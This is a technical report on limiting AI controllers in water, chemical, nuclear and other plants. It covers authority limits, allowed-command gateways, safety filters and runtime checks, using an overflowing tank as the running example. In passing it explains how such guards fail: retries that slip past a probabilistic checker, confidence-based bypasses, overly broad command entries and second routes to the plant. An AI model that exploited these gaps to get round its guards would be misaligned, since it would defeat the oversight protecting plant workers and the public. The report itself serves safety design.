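# Limited authority, redundancy and independent monitoring for AI that controls critical infrastructure

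## Control, protection and where AI enters a plant

Waterworks, power stations, gas plants and chemical factories run on automatic control. Instruments measure levels, pressures and temperatures. Computers compare the readings with the values the operators want and adjust pumps and valves in response. In some of these plants, a learned model now does part of this work. In this report, an AI controller is a learned model whose outputs change the physical plant, either directly or by changing the targets of other controllers.

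Engineers who install an AI controller generally plan for it to make mistakes. They limit what it can command, filter out unsafe commands, keep a simpler backup controller ready, fit a separate system that can stop the plant, duplicate the sensors, watch for conditions that were not in the model's training data, and make sure people can take over. Most of these precautions are far older than machine learning. Engineers developed them for simple, well-understood controllers, and how well they work for AI is an open question.

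### The control loop

In a control loop, a sensor takes a measurement and a controller compares it with the setpoint, the value the operators want. The controller works out a correction from the difference, and an actuator, such as a pump or valve, carries it out. The sensor then measures the result and the cycle repeats.

Take a water tank with a cross-section of 20 m² that overflows when the level reaches 5.0 m. A pump fills it. An AI controller sets the inflow anywhere between 0 and 0.20 m³/s and issues a new command every 10 seconds. Customers draw water from the outlet, but the outflow may fall to zero, for instance when a repair crew closes a valve downstream. The level *h* changes at a rate equal to the net flow divided by the area:

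d*h*/d*t* = (inflow − outflow) / 20 m²

With the pump at full flow and the outlet shut, the water level rises at 0.20 / 20 = 0.01 m/s, or 1 cm per second. It can rise 10 cm between commands. Starting from 3.0 m, the tank overflows in 200 seconds.

The safe set is the set of plant states that breach no hazardous limit. For the tank, with overflow as the only hazard, it is every level below 5.0 m. Being in the safe set does not guarantee that the plant will still be there a minute later. At 4.95 m, with full inflow and a closed outlet, the tank is still in the safe set but will overflow in 5 seconds, possibly before even a flawless AI issues another command.

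A safe state is a condition the plant can enter and stay in without harm. For the tank, this is simply having the pump off. Other plants are harder to put into a safe state and keep there. *Control systems*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, separates passive protective actions, such as removing power, from active ones that have to continue, such as emergency cooling. An active measure works only as long as its own electricity, air or water supply does.

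### Control and protection

The control system keeps the plant productive by making small adjustments all day to hold the process within its normal operating limits. The protection system exists only to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit, and it may not act for years. In the tank it could be a float switch that cuts the pump's power at some level below 5.0 m. Engineers call this kind of shutdown a trip. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is good justification. An interlock blocks a dangerous action in advance, for example by keeping the pump from starting while the outlet is shut, and releases once the condition clears.

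HSE wants the protection system to be sufficiently independent of the control system. Where the two share sensors, wiring, power or maintenance procedures, it wants designers to account for the possible effects. In the tank example, if the level sensor sticks at 3.0 m, the AI keeps filling the tank, and a trip that reads the same sensor never acts.

Fuel depots exploded after tanks overflowed at Buncefield in England in 2005 and at CAPECO in Puerto Rico in 2009, with no AI involved. Level instruments were malfunctioning in both accidents, according to Process Instrumentation's *A systemic approach to storage tank overfill protection*. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, by Chambers, Wilday and Turner, recounts that after Buncefield the official investigators recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling.

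The control and protection systems are separate, but each time the control system lets the plant drift to a limit, it places a demand on the protection system, and each demand is another chance for the protection to fail. HSE does not let a plant owner claim a failure rate better than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years, for a control system that was not engineered to safety standards. It also treats a protection system as "low demand" only if it has to act no more than once a year. An AI controller that made one serious mistake a month would make the tank's float switch act far more often than that, so a switch specified for rare emergencies would be unsuitable.

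An owner's label does not determine whether a system counts as a safety system. Where nobody has yet assessed the risk, HSE tells its inspectors to treat an instrumented system as performing a safety function if, in their opinion, its action helps prevent an event that could seriously hurt someone. If staff at the waterworks rely on the AI to keep the tank from flooding an occupied pump room, the AI may count as a safety system and would then have to meet requirements that its designers probably never considered.

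### A ladder of authority

Control authority is the range, speed and duration of physical change that a controller can cause. How much of it an AI has depends on where its output goes.

With the least authority, the AI only advises. It might recommend cutting the tank's inflow to 0.12 m³/s, and an operator enters the number or ignores it. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes a current product of this kind, a set of agents meant to help operators of power and water plants resolve problems faster. With more authority, the AI changes setpoints. It might raise the level setpoint from 3.0 m to 3.5 m, while a conventional controller runs the pump and still enforces its own limits. With the most authority, the AI moves the actuators itself, as it does in the tank.

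ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic-rubber maker, has moved an AI model from advising operators to controlling a process directly. Its operators had been adjusting two valves on a distillation tower about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports the company's account of the change. Engineers trained the model by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) on a simulator built from plant data. For six months the model only recommended valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. Then, in January and February 2022, it ran the process directly for 35 days without a manual takeover. Rule-based limits constrained its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. Yokogawa (2023),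 the control-equipment company that supplied the system, announced that ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. The system has now been in service for more than four years.

Direct control by AI is becoming more common. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several AI agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, after a three-phase introduction, and that early results show 10 to 15 percent less steam and solvent use. A year later the company made AI functions a standard part of its plant control system, on sale from 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

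The nuclear industry uses a different scale, based on who makes the decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version runs from Level 0, with no AI, through human decisions that AI assists (Level 1) or augments (Level 2), to machine decisions under human supervision (Level 3) and machine decisions with no human intervention (Level 4). *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), adopts this scale and adds that most proposed uses in nuclear plants are still pilots. An AI that drives a pump is at Level 3 if an operator watches it and at Level 4 if the site is unattended, even though its control authority is the same in both cases.

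Engineers locate these rungs in a real plant using the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial computers and networks into layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI at each layer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries.

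| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses CISA lists | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data | Level sensor, pump |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that run one process | Compact models for anomaly detection, load balancing, keeping a known safe state | The computer that drives the pump |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the control system for one area | Early signs of equipment trouble | Screen and setpoints for the tank |
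| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, site management | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators | Records for every tank on site |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Workflow tools, data analysis, language models | Planning and billing |

An AI that only advises sends its output to a screen on Level 2 or 3. One that changes setpoints sends them to a controller on Level 1 or 2, and one that gives direct commands sends them through Level 1 to the pump on Level 0. Nearly all the uses in CISA's list are for monitoring or prediction, so ENEOS and Fadhili have already gone further than most of the uses listed.

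The lowest level an AI's output can reach without a person in between matters more than the level where the software runs. CISA puts most language models on the business network, far from the pump. But if somebody writes a script that copies a model's recommended inflow straight into the pump's controller, the model has all the authority of the top rung. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because trouble can escalate before operators notice it, and in the tank they might have 200 seconds.

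### Three uses of AI around safety

A safety function brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. An example is cutting the pump's power before the tank overflows. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes three ways AI can relate to safety functions.

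The AI may be part of the safety function, such as a neural network that monitors the tank through a camera and cuts the power when the water appears too high. An error there disables the protection itself, and some functional safety standards forbid this arrangement. CISA writes that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants.

Alternatively, the AI may run the equipment while separate safety functions that contain no AI protect it, as when a float switch protects the AI-controlled pump. Limited authority, redundancy and independent monitoring apply mainly to this second arrangement, which ENEOS chose. Its production technology manager, Yoshiro Sakura, told Yokogawa's user conference in 2026 that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier."

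The third use of AI is as a design tool, for example when an engineer asks a language model to draft the code for the trip. No AI is running when the water rises, but a mistake the model made months earlier may still be in the code.

ISO/IEC concentrate on the first and third uses. For the second, engineers can draw on the much older practice of separating control from protection. The safety claim can then rest on a switch and a relay that technicians know how to test, and nobody has to prove anything about the inside of a neural network. The drawback is that a guard (any component outside the AI that can alter, block or override its commands) has to cope with the worst command the AI can send, at the worst moment. For the tank, that means full inflow with the outlet shut, however well the AI has performed so far.

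### Why AI failures differ from worn-out parts

Pump bearings fail at random. Their maker can estimate a failure rate from thousands of similar bearings, and a second pump helps a great deal because two bearings rarely fail in the same hour. According to ISO/IEC, functional safety first dealt with random failures like these, but its focus shifted as software, which fails systematically, took over more of the work. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, so engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, the procedures or whatever else produced it. Replacing the computer and running the same program leaves the fault in place.

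Ordinary control software has this problem too, but it comes with a specification that states, for example, what the program should do when a tank is nearly full, so a reviewer can check the code against it. Nobody writes such rules for a learned controller. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs score well on recorded data or in a simulator, and those numbers then determine what it does in any situation. ISO/IEC point out that a model will be wrong where its training data lack important cases, and that adding more examples of common conditions can make it fit rare but real ones less well.

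Suppose the tank's AI trained on ten years of records in which customers always drew some water. It may have learned to command full inflow at 4.0 m because demand always pulled the level back down. One night a main bursts and a crew closes the outlet. The AI commands 0.20 m³/s, and the tank overflows 100 seconds later, although nothing in the control system has broken. A second copy of the model on another computer would have issued the same command, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. If the utility runs the same model on forty tanks, all forty have this flaw.

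Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA notes, so two copies may answer the same input differently. The copies still share the same training and its gaps, and the randomness mostly makes a fault harder to reproduce.

Plants also change after training ends. IAEA expects a model's performance to get worse the further conditions move from its training data, and CISA lists changes to the production process as one cause. Letting the model keep learning in service may help, but ISO/IEC warn that its behaviour then moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Performance does not always decline. The ENEOS model coped with seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in its raw material, and Control Global reports no model-related problems in its four years of service. But those changes recur every day or every year. Engineers can estimate a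 bearing's failure rate by counting how many bearings fail. An AI controller's failure rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the plant enters situations that the training data didn't cover, and usually nobody has counted those.

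## Limiting what the AI can command

Nobody can predict how often the tank's AI will command full inflow at the wrong moment, but engineers can limit the harm by fixing in advance how far, how fast and for how long the AI can change the plant's operation. A fixed limit does not require judging whether a particular command is sensible, and a technician can test it with the AI switched off.

### Time to hazard

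To size a limit, engineers can work out how long the plant would take to reach the hazard if the AI did the worst thing the limit permits. With the water at level *L*, the tank has room for another (5.0 − *L*) metres of water over its cross-section *A* of 20 m². Dividing that volume by the net inflow *q* gives the time left:

*t* = *A*(5.0 − *L*) / *q*

At 4.0 m, the tank has room for another 20 m³. With the outlet shut and the pump at its full 0.20 m³/s, the tank overflows in 100 seconds. Limiting the pump to 0.10 m³/s extends that to 200 seconds.

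While the outlet stays shut, any cap above zero only delays the overflow, so a cap is useful only if somebody or something stops the pump before then. Rearranging the formula gives the largest flow that leaves a chosen amount of time. If an operator needs 180 seconds to notice an alarm and stop the pump, the flow at 4.0 m can be at most 20 / 180, or about 0.11 m³/s. At 4.5 m the same flow leaves only 90 seconds. A fixed cap therefore has to suit the highest level at which the tank normally runs. The filters in the next section instead tighten the limit as the water rises.

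### Range, rate and running total

A range clamp replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. If the cap is 0.10 m³/s and the AI commands 0.17, the pump receives 0.10. The rule "if the command is above 0.10, send 0.10" lets through the value that computers use for an undefined result, because that value never counts as greater than a number. A safer rule accepts only numbers between 0 and 0.10 and uses a default for everything else. The clamp does not use the level sensor, so it still works when the sensor is stuck at 3.0 m.

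A rate limit restricts how quickly the command can change. Suppose the inflow may rise by no more than 0.001 m³/s every second. The pump is off, the water stands at 4.0 m with the outlet shut, and the AI commands full flow. The pump takes 200 seconds to reach 0.20 m³/s and delivers 20 m³ in that time, at which point the tank overflows. The cap of 0.10 m³/s also gave 200 seconds, but the rate limit lets the AI use the pump's full range for ordinary work. If the pump is already at full flow when the outlet shuts, however, the rate limit doesn't help, and the tank overflows in 100 seconds, as it would without the limit.

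Rate limits can also cause accidents. Suppose the pump is at full flow and the tank level is 4.0 m when the outlet shuts, and the AI correctly commands zero flow at once. If the limit applies to decreases as well as increases, the pump takes 200 seconds to stop and delivers another 20 m³, which is enough to fill the tank to the brim. If the level starts any higher, the tank overflows. The designer should limit only increases and let the pump stop as fast as the pipework can withstand.

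Small permitted steps can add up to a large change. If the AI sets the target level instead of the pump speed, and may move the target by 0.1 m per command, twenty commands over 200 seconds could raise it from 3.0 m to 5.0 m without breaking the rule. A limit on accumulated change prevents this by measuring from a fixed point, so that the target can never be more than 0.5 m from 3.0 m, however many commands the AI sends. Some designs instead use an allowance that renews, such as 0.5 m a day, in which case the rule for renewing it matters as much as its size.

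Commands also need an expiry time. If the network link fails just after the AI has commanded full inflow, a pump controller that holds the last command will keep filling the tank. With an expiry of 30 seconds, or three missed commands, the level rises by at most 30 cm before the controller falls back to a default. If the AI runs several pumps, the limit must cover their combined flow, because two pumps capped at 0.10 m³/s each can together deliver 0.20 m³/s.

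### Allowed commands for language models

Unlike the tank's AI, which produces a number, an agent built on a language model produces text that other software turns into actions. These could include silencing an alarm or loading a new program into the pump's controller. With an allowed-command list, the software carries out only the few actions on the list. At the waterworks, the list might let the agent read the level and the outflow, set the inflow between 0 and 0.10 m³/s, and stop the pump. A list of forbidden commands is weaker because its author has to think of every harmful command.

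The entries on the list of permitted commands have to be narrow, because an entry such as "run this script" permits anything the script can do. The list also doesn't restrict timing. Setting the inflow to 0.10 m³/s is permitted, but it will eventually flood the pump room if the outlet is shut. So each entry needs its own limits on range, rate and total.

A separate program between the model and the plant should check each command against the limits. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never set the inflow above 0.10", does not enforce a limit, because it is only another input to the model and the model's output may violate it.

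Engineers have also restricted the actions available to other kinds of AI. Chatzidakis (2026) presented a semi-autonomous control design, tested at Purdue University's research reactor, in which fixed rules first narrow the set of possible actions. A learned model then forecasts the result of each remaining action, and the software scores the forecasts, rejects any action that is forecast to exceed a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest. A bad forecast can let an unsafe action past this later check, but it can't restore an action that the fixed rules have already removed.

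### Keeping limits out of the AI's reach

Developers often put limits inside the AI's own program, where they are easy to write. But retraining or a software update may remove them, and a fault in the program can disable both the AI and its limits. The limits that the safety argument depends on should be enforced by downstream equipment whose settings the AI has no permission to change.

| Limit | Where to enforce it | What would defeat it |
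|---|---|---|
| Range clamp | The pump's local controller or motor drive | An AI account with permission to edit the settings |
| Rate limit | The local controller | A restart that erases the last command from memory |
| Limit on accumulated change | A counter in the local controller | A routine event that resets the counter |
| Allowed-command list | A gateway program that holds the only login to the control network | A second route to the plant, or an entry broad enough to cover anything |
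| Physical limit | The pump, pipe or actuator | Somebody fitting a bigger one |

A physical limit is the hardest to bypass. If the pump can deliver only 0.10 m³/s, no software error or intruder can make it deliver more. An operator who urgently needs more water can't exceed the limit either.

### A weak rod in a small reactor

In July 2026 researchers used a physical limit of this kind on PUR-1, Purdue's nuclear research reactor in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how computers in Idaho, linked to the reactor through a cloud service in Virginia, calculated movements of an auxiliary control rod to keep the reactor's power steady. The team began with a conventional automatic loop and then added a reinforcement learning model. Nobody on site moved a control rod by hand. Chris Ritter, who directs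 AI research at the laboratory, said that "the reactor's own safety controls always have the final say in this experiment."

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes what is evidently the same rod. It is a sealed plastic container of indium foils that a small motor moves in the reactor pool. The rod belongs to a separate test rig with its own controller. Readings from the reactor leave through a one-way data link, and commands from the outside computers go only to the rig, so the AI has no electronic path to the reactor's three main control rods. One of the controllers built for the rod also plans the rod's movements within limits on power and how fast it changes, but those limits are part of the same software as the controller.

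The size of the rod's effect matters more than the software. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. Power is constant at zero reactivity and grows above it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Facility Operating License* for PUR-1 allows a movable experiment to change reactivity by at most 0.003. The rod appears to fit the license's definition of a movable experiment, which covers equipment meant to move in or near the core while the reactor runs. The 0.003 limit is about 40 percent of the reactor's delayed neutron fraction, which Theos and colleagues put at 0.0075. When reactivity is below that fraction, the chain reaction can't grow without neutrons that emerge after a delay, so it grows slowly enough to control.

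According to the licence, moving an experiment of the maximum permitted size makes the power change by less than 12 percent per second. The safety system must start a setback, an automatic reduction in power, by the time the rate reaches 8 percent per second, and a scram, or immediate shutdown, by 15 percent. Another scram acts at 12 kW, far below the 98.6 kW at which water at the fuel would begin to boil. So the worst command the AI could send ought to cause a setback at most. The Commission also applies the 0.003 limit to the sum of all movable and unsecured experiments, so that one failure affecting all of them cannot cause a worse accident than the analysis covers.

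That margin made it safe to test a control system with known errors. Theos and colleagues found that their computer model of the reactor missed the measured power by an average of 9.2 percent over a full operating cycle. The rod's ultrasonic position sensor also gave occasional false readings because its signal bounced off nearby objects. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the team kept operation steady but gives no figures for how well the learning model performed. The arrangement may not scale up easily. PUR-1 runs at 10 kW or less, and a rod strong enough to make a power station follow demand would be much harder to make harmless.

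### Cooling plant and distillation

Commercial operators have mostly had to rely on limits in software, because their AI has to control important equipment. Google gave an AI direct control of cooling in several of its data centres in 2018, two years after it began using one to advise the operators. According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against a list of constraints written by the operators. It then sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again against its own constraints. If the AI broke a constraint, or an operator switched it off, conventional rules took over.

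Energy use per unit of cooling was about 12 percent below its historical level at launch, and nine months later it was about 30 percent below that level. Google had deliberately confined the AI to a narrow part of the operating range. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that this sacrificed some savings and wrote that the company would widen the boundaries as the technology matured.

The AI on the ENEOS distillation tower moves two valves within rule-based limits. It runs inside the control system that the operators already used, and Yokogawa's head of products told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that this helped to reassure them. Yokogawa reports that steam use fell by 40 percent compared with manual control, but this figure covers only the steam used to hold the tower's liquid level, not the whole plant's use. The same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during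 a maintenance shutdown.

These are good results for efficiency and reliability, though they come from the companies that built, sold or bought the systems, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. They are weak evidence about the limits, because neither Google nor ENEOS has said in these accounts how often a limit changed or blocked a command. Frequent interventions would mean that the AI was often wrong and the limits were needed. If there were none, the AI behaved well under the conditions it met, but the limits have not yet been seriously tested.

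Power grids may be the next infrastructure that AI controls. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. A tool that went further and switched equipment at many substations would need a limit on the combined effect of its switching, for the same reason that the tank needs a limit on the combined effect of its pumps.

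### How the limit on MCAS failed

The best-documented failure of a limit on authority comes from aviation and involved no AI. The Boeing 737 MAX has flight-control software called MCAS, which adjusts how the aircraft handles as its nose pitches up or down at certain speeds and angles of attack, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a sensor indicated that this angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

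Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. It later raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, according to the Indonesian investigation of the first crash, as reported in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019). AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing had rated the danger of a malfunction too low to require simulator tests of the full 2.5 degrees or of repeated false activations.

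The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation separately. After a reset, MCAS could move the tail again, and the FAA (2020) lists these repeated commands as a safety issue, along with the amount of authority and the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Two full activations would move the tail 5 degrees, more than eight times the original figure, unless the pilots reversed the first one in time. The waterworks would have the same problem if it let its AI raise the target level by 0.5 m, then allowed another 0.5 m every time an operator corrected it.

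The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes warnings Boeing had about MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. On a 2016 test flight, repeated activations gave a test pilot trouble. A Boeing employee who acted on the FAA's behalf questioned the behaviour. Boeing concluded that it broke no real requirement and made minor adjustments, and nobody passed the concern to the FAA. In a flight simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's design assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, as FAA guidance allowed.

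A sensor fault started the sequence (a later section covers duplicate sensors), but a limit on the total movement would have applied whatever the sensor indicated. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* reports that the redesigned MCAS has a cap on its overall authority and switches off if the two sensors disagree. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, which draws on the FAA's summary, says that MCAS gets one nose-down input per episode of high angle of attack, and that the pilots' use of the electric trim switches no longer allows another.

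An owner who gives an AI more authority after a few good years, as Google planned to, can repeat Boeing's mistake. Raising the cap on flow into the tank from 0.10 to 0.20 m³/s cuts the time to overflow from 200 seconds to 100. An alarm procedure that takes an operator 180 seconds would then be too slow, even though neither the alarm nor the procedure had changed. Each change in authority therefore requires a new calculation using measured response times.

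### When tight limits get in the way

Limits also stop the AI from taking drastic action when the plant needs it. Suppose firefighters draw 0.18 m³/s from the tank. The pump could keep up at its full 0.20 m³/s, but with the cap at 0.10 m³/s the tank loses 0.08 m³/s and runs dry from 3.0 m in 12.5 minutes. Leaving one direction free, as with the pump that may stop instantly, does not solve this, because the tank can now run dry as well as overflow.

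Loosening the AI's limits for emergencies is hard to justify. Emergencies are rare, so they are the conditions its training data are least likely to cover, and the owner would be giving it more authority where there is the least evidence that it will use it well. It is better to give the extra authority to operators or another system. The ENEOS operators can switch the AI off and run the tower through the conventional control system, and PUR-1 keeps its main control rods for its operators and safety system. At the waterworks, twelve minutes is enough for an operator to override the cap.

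Withholding authority from an AI and leaving it to an operator works only if the operator has time to act. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, describes PACMAN, software that hands control decisions in a fusion device to AI because the hot particles can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second. Its developers tested it in five experiments on a real device. No operator can step in that quickly, so any authority withheld from the AI has to go to another automatic system that is just as fast. Without one, a tight limit on the AI may itself let the plant reach a hazardous state.

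In slower plants, the objection is a reason to provide a good override. For the tank, this could be a key switch beside the pump that allows the full 0.20 m³/s, wired so that the AI cannot operate it.

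## Filters that correct each command

A fixed cap on the tank's inflow is tighter than necessary whenever the water is low. A safety filter is a guard that sets a new limit for each command. When the AI proposes an inflow, the filter uses the current water level to calculate which inflows would keep the tank safe. If the proposed inflow is one of them, the filter sends it to the pump unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the closest safe inflow.

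### A filter for the tank

Suppose the gap between the water and the rim may shrink by at most 5 percent in each 10-second step. At level *L* the gap is 5.0 − *L* metres. The filter assumes that the outlet is shut, since it could shut at any moment, so an inflow *q* raises the water by 10*q* / 20 metres per step. Keeping that rise within 5 percent of the gap gives the limit:

*q* ≤ 0.05 × 20 × (5.0 − *L*) / 10

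The limit is 0.10 m³/s at 4.0 m, 0.05 m³/s at 4.5 m and zero at the rim. If the AI commands 0.17 m³/s at 4.0 m, the filter reduces the command to 0.10 m³/s. At 3.0 m and below, the limit is at or above the pump's maximum of 0.20 m³/s, so the filter changes nothing.

Suppose the AI commands full inflow indefinitely with the outlet shut. Without the filter, the tank overflows 200 seconds after the level leaves 3.0 m. With the filter, at least 95 percent of the gap remains after each step, so the gap takes almost ten minutes to shrink to 10 cm and never closes completely.

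The filter also handles the firefighters' demand of 0.18 m³/s, which emptied the tank under the fixed cap. At a water level of 3.0 m, it allows the full inflow of 0.20 m³/s, so the pump keeps up. Unlike a range clamp, however, the filter depends on the level sensor. If the sensor stuck at 3.0 m, the filter would allow full inflow until the tank overflowed.

### Barrier functions

A set of states is forward invariant if a plant that starts in the set never leaves it. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the plant and its controller. The set of tank levels below the rim is not forward invariant when the AI controls the pump without the filter, but it is when the filter corrects the AI's commands, provided that the filter's model of the tank is right.

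Engineers often get forward invariance from a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the tank, *h* can be the gap, 5.0 − *L*. In the definition used by Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, *h* qualifies only if every state offers at least one available command that satisfies

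d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and grows as *h* grows. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly *h* is allowed to fall, and at the edge it must not fall at all. For the tank, α(*h*) = 0.005*h* per second gives the same limit as the 5 percent rule.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step, where *u* is the command it sends and *u*<sub>AI</sub> is the one the AI proposed:

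minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>AI</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*) and the actuators' own limits

With one pump, the filter applies the smaller of the AI's command and the limit. With two pumps, it also has to divide the reduction between them. If the AI proposes 0.12 and 0.06 m³/s at 4.0 m, where the total may be only 0.10, the filter has to remove 0.08. It minimizes the sum of the squared changes by taking 0.04 from each pump, so they run at 0.08 and 0.02.

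The requirement that a suitable command always exists is easy to overlook. A 20 percent rule would allow full inflow up to 4.5 m, which is safe if the pump stops at once. But a pump that needs 200 seconds to wind down from full flow delivers another 20 m³ while it slows, and at 4.5 m the tank has room for only 10. By the time the filter starts to reduce the flow, no command can prevent an overflow. An action that breaks no limit now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. With the slow pump, the barrier function has to include the pump's speed as well as the water level, or α has to be small enough for the pump to keep up. The 5 percent rule starts slowing the pump at 3.0 m, which is early enough.

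### Reachability, prediction and shields

A filter can also use reachability analysis, instead of barrier functions, to decide which commands are safe. It relies on an advance calculation of every state from which some sequence of commands could still avoid the hazard, and it intervenes only at the boundary of the region these states form. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls a filter perfect if it changes a command only when that command would immediately take the plant out of the region. For a tank whose pump stops at once, the perfect filter would allow full inflow up to 4.9 m.

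The calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it is too large for most plants. Dividing the water level and the pump speed into 100 values each gives 10,000 combinations to check. Ten connected tanks, each with the same two variables, give 10⁴⁰ combinations. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites this "curse of dimensionality" as the reason the method is impractical for systems with many variables.

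A predictive safety filter avoids the problem by examining only the current state, while the plant runs. It simulates the AI's command and searches for follow-up commands that would keep the plant within its limits over a set time, called the prediction horizon. If it finds none, it looks for the nearest command that does have a safe continuation. The plant must also end the horizon in a state from which it can stay within its limits. Suppose the slow pump is at full flow, the water is at 4.3 m, and the filter looks only 60 seconds ahead. After ten more seconds of full flow followed by braking, the water would be about 16 cm below the rim at the end of the minute, which looks acceptable. But the pump would still be running at 0.15 m³/s, and the tank would overflow soon afterwards. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) adds predictive filters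 to a learned controller for a real machine, which had strayed up to 1.9 m from its intended path.

Some AI controllers choose from a list of actions, such as "start pump 2" or "open line 12", where there may be no sensible nearest command. A shield for such a controller marks each action as permitted or forbidden. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) explains that a classical shield guarantees the system never reaches a bad state and is maximally permissive, meaning it never blocks a controller that was already safe. Both guarantees depend on being able to keep the system safe with certainty. Where every action carries some risk, limiting the risk of each one is not enough, because a 1 percent chance of failure per action gives a 63 percent chance of at least one failure over 100 independent actions. The paper finds that no shield in that setting can be both safe and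 maximally permissive.

Shields can also operate during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shielded agents with an unshielded one as they learn to cross a small simulated world containing lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early with few safety violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training, so its reward was not evidence that it behaved safely.

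### When the AI can try again

Some filters do not calculate the permitted commands at all. A learned model or a statistical test examines each proposal and accepts or rejects it. This works less well than its error rate suggests, because a planner built on a language model may simply make another proposal after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal 5 percent of the time. If the AI makes ten unsafe proposals and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

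1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving each unsafe proposal, and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of 50 is 92 percent. Ordinary retrying is enough to create this risk, even if the AI isn't looking for a weakness. With ten proposals, the risk stays at 5 percent if the check errs on all ten or none, but reaches 50 percent if it never errs on more than one.

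Wan and colleagues address this by calculating the whole set of permitted commands before looking at any proposal. For the tank, the set is every inflow from zero to the filter's limit. The calculation may be wrong, but retrying no longer makes an error more likely to matter, because a command outside the set stays outside it however often the AI proposes it. They prove in their first theorem that, for the worst possible AI, the probability of executing an unsafe command at a given step equals the probability that the set contains at least one. Unsafe commands here include any that would prevent the plant's fallback from taking over safely.

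The theorem also limits the risk over a longer period: the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the risks at each step, plus the risk that the fallback's own safety argument is wrong. The tank's AI issues about 3.15 million commands a year, so a one-in-a-million risk per command would add up to a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the set by a fixed procedure with no randomness or sampling, so that the only statistical question is whether the estimate of the plant's state is right. That estimate has to be right for all the variables at once. If 13 independent measurements each have a 95 percent chance of being within their stated error, there is only a 51 percent chance that all 13 are.

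The guarantee holds only if the filter checks every command before it reaches the actuator and the fallback takes over whenever a command is outside the permitted set. The AI also must not influence that set through unverified information. For example, a rule that skips the check when the AI reports high confidence would let a badly calibrated AI's commands through whenever it was confidently wrong.

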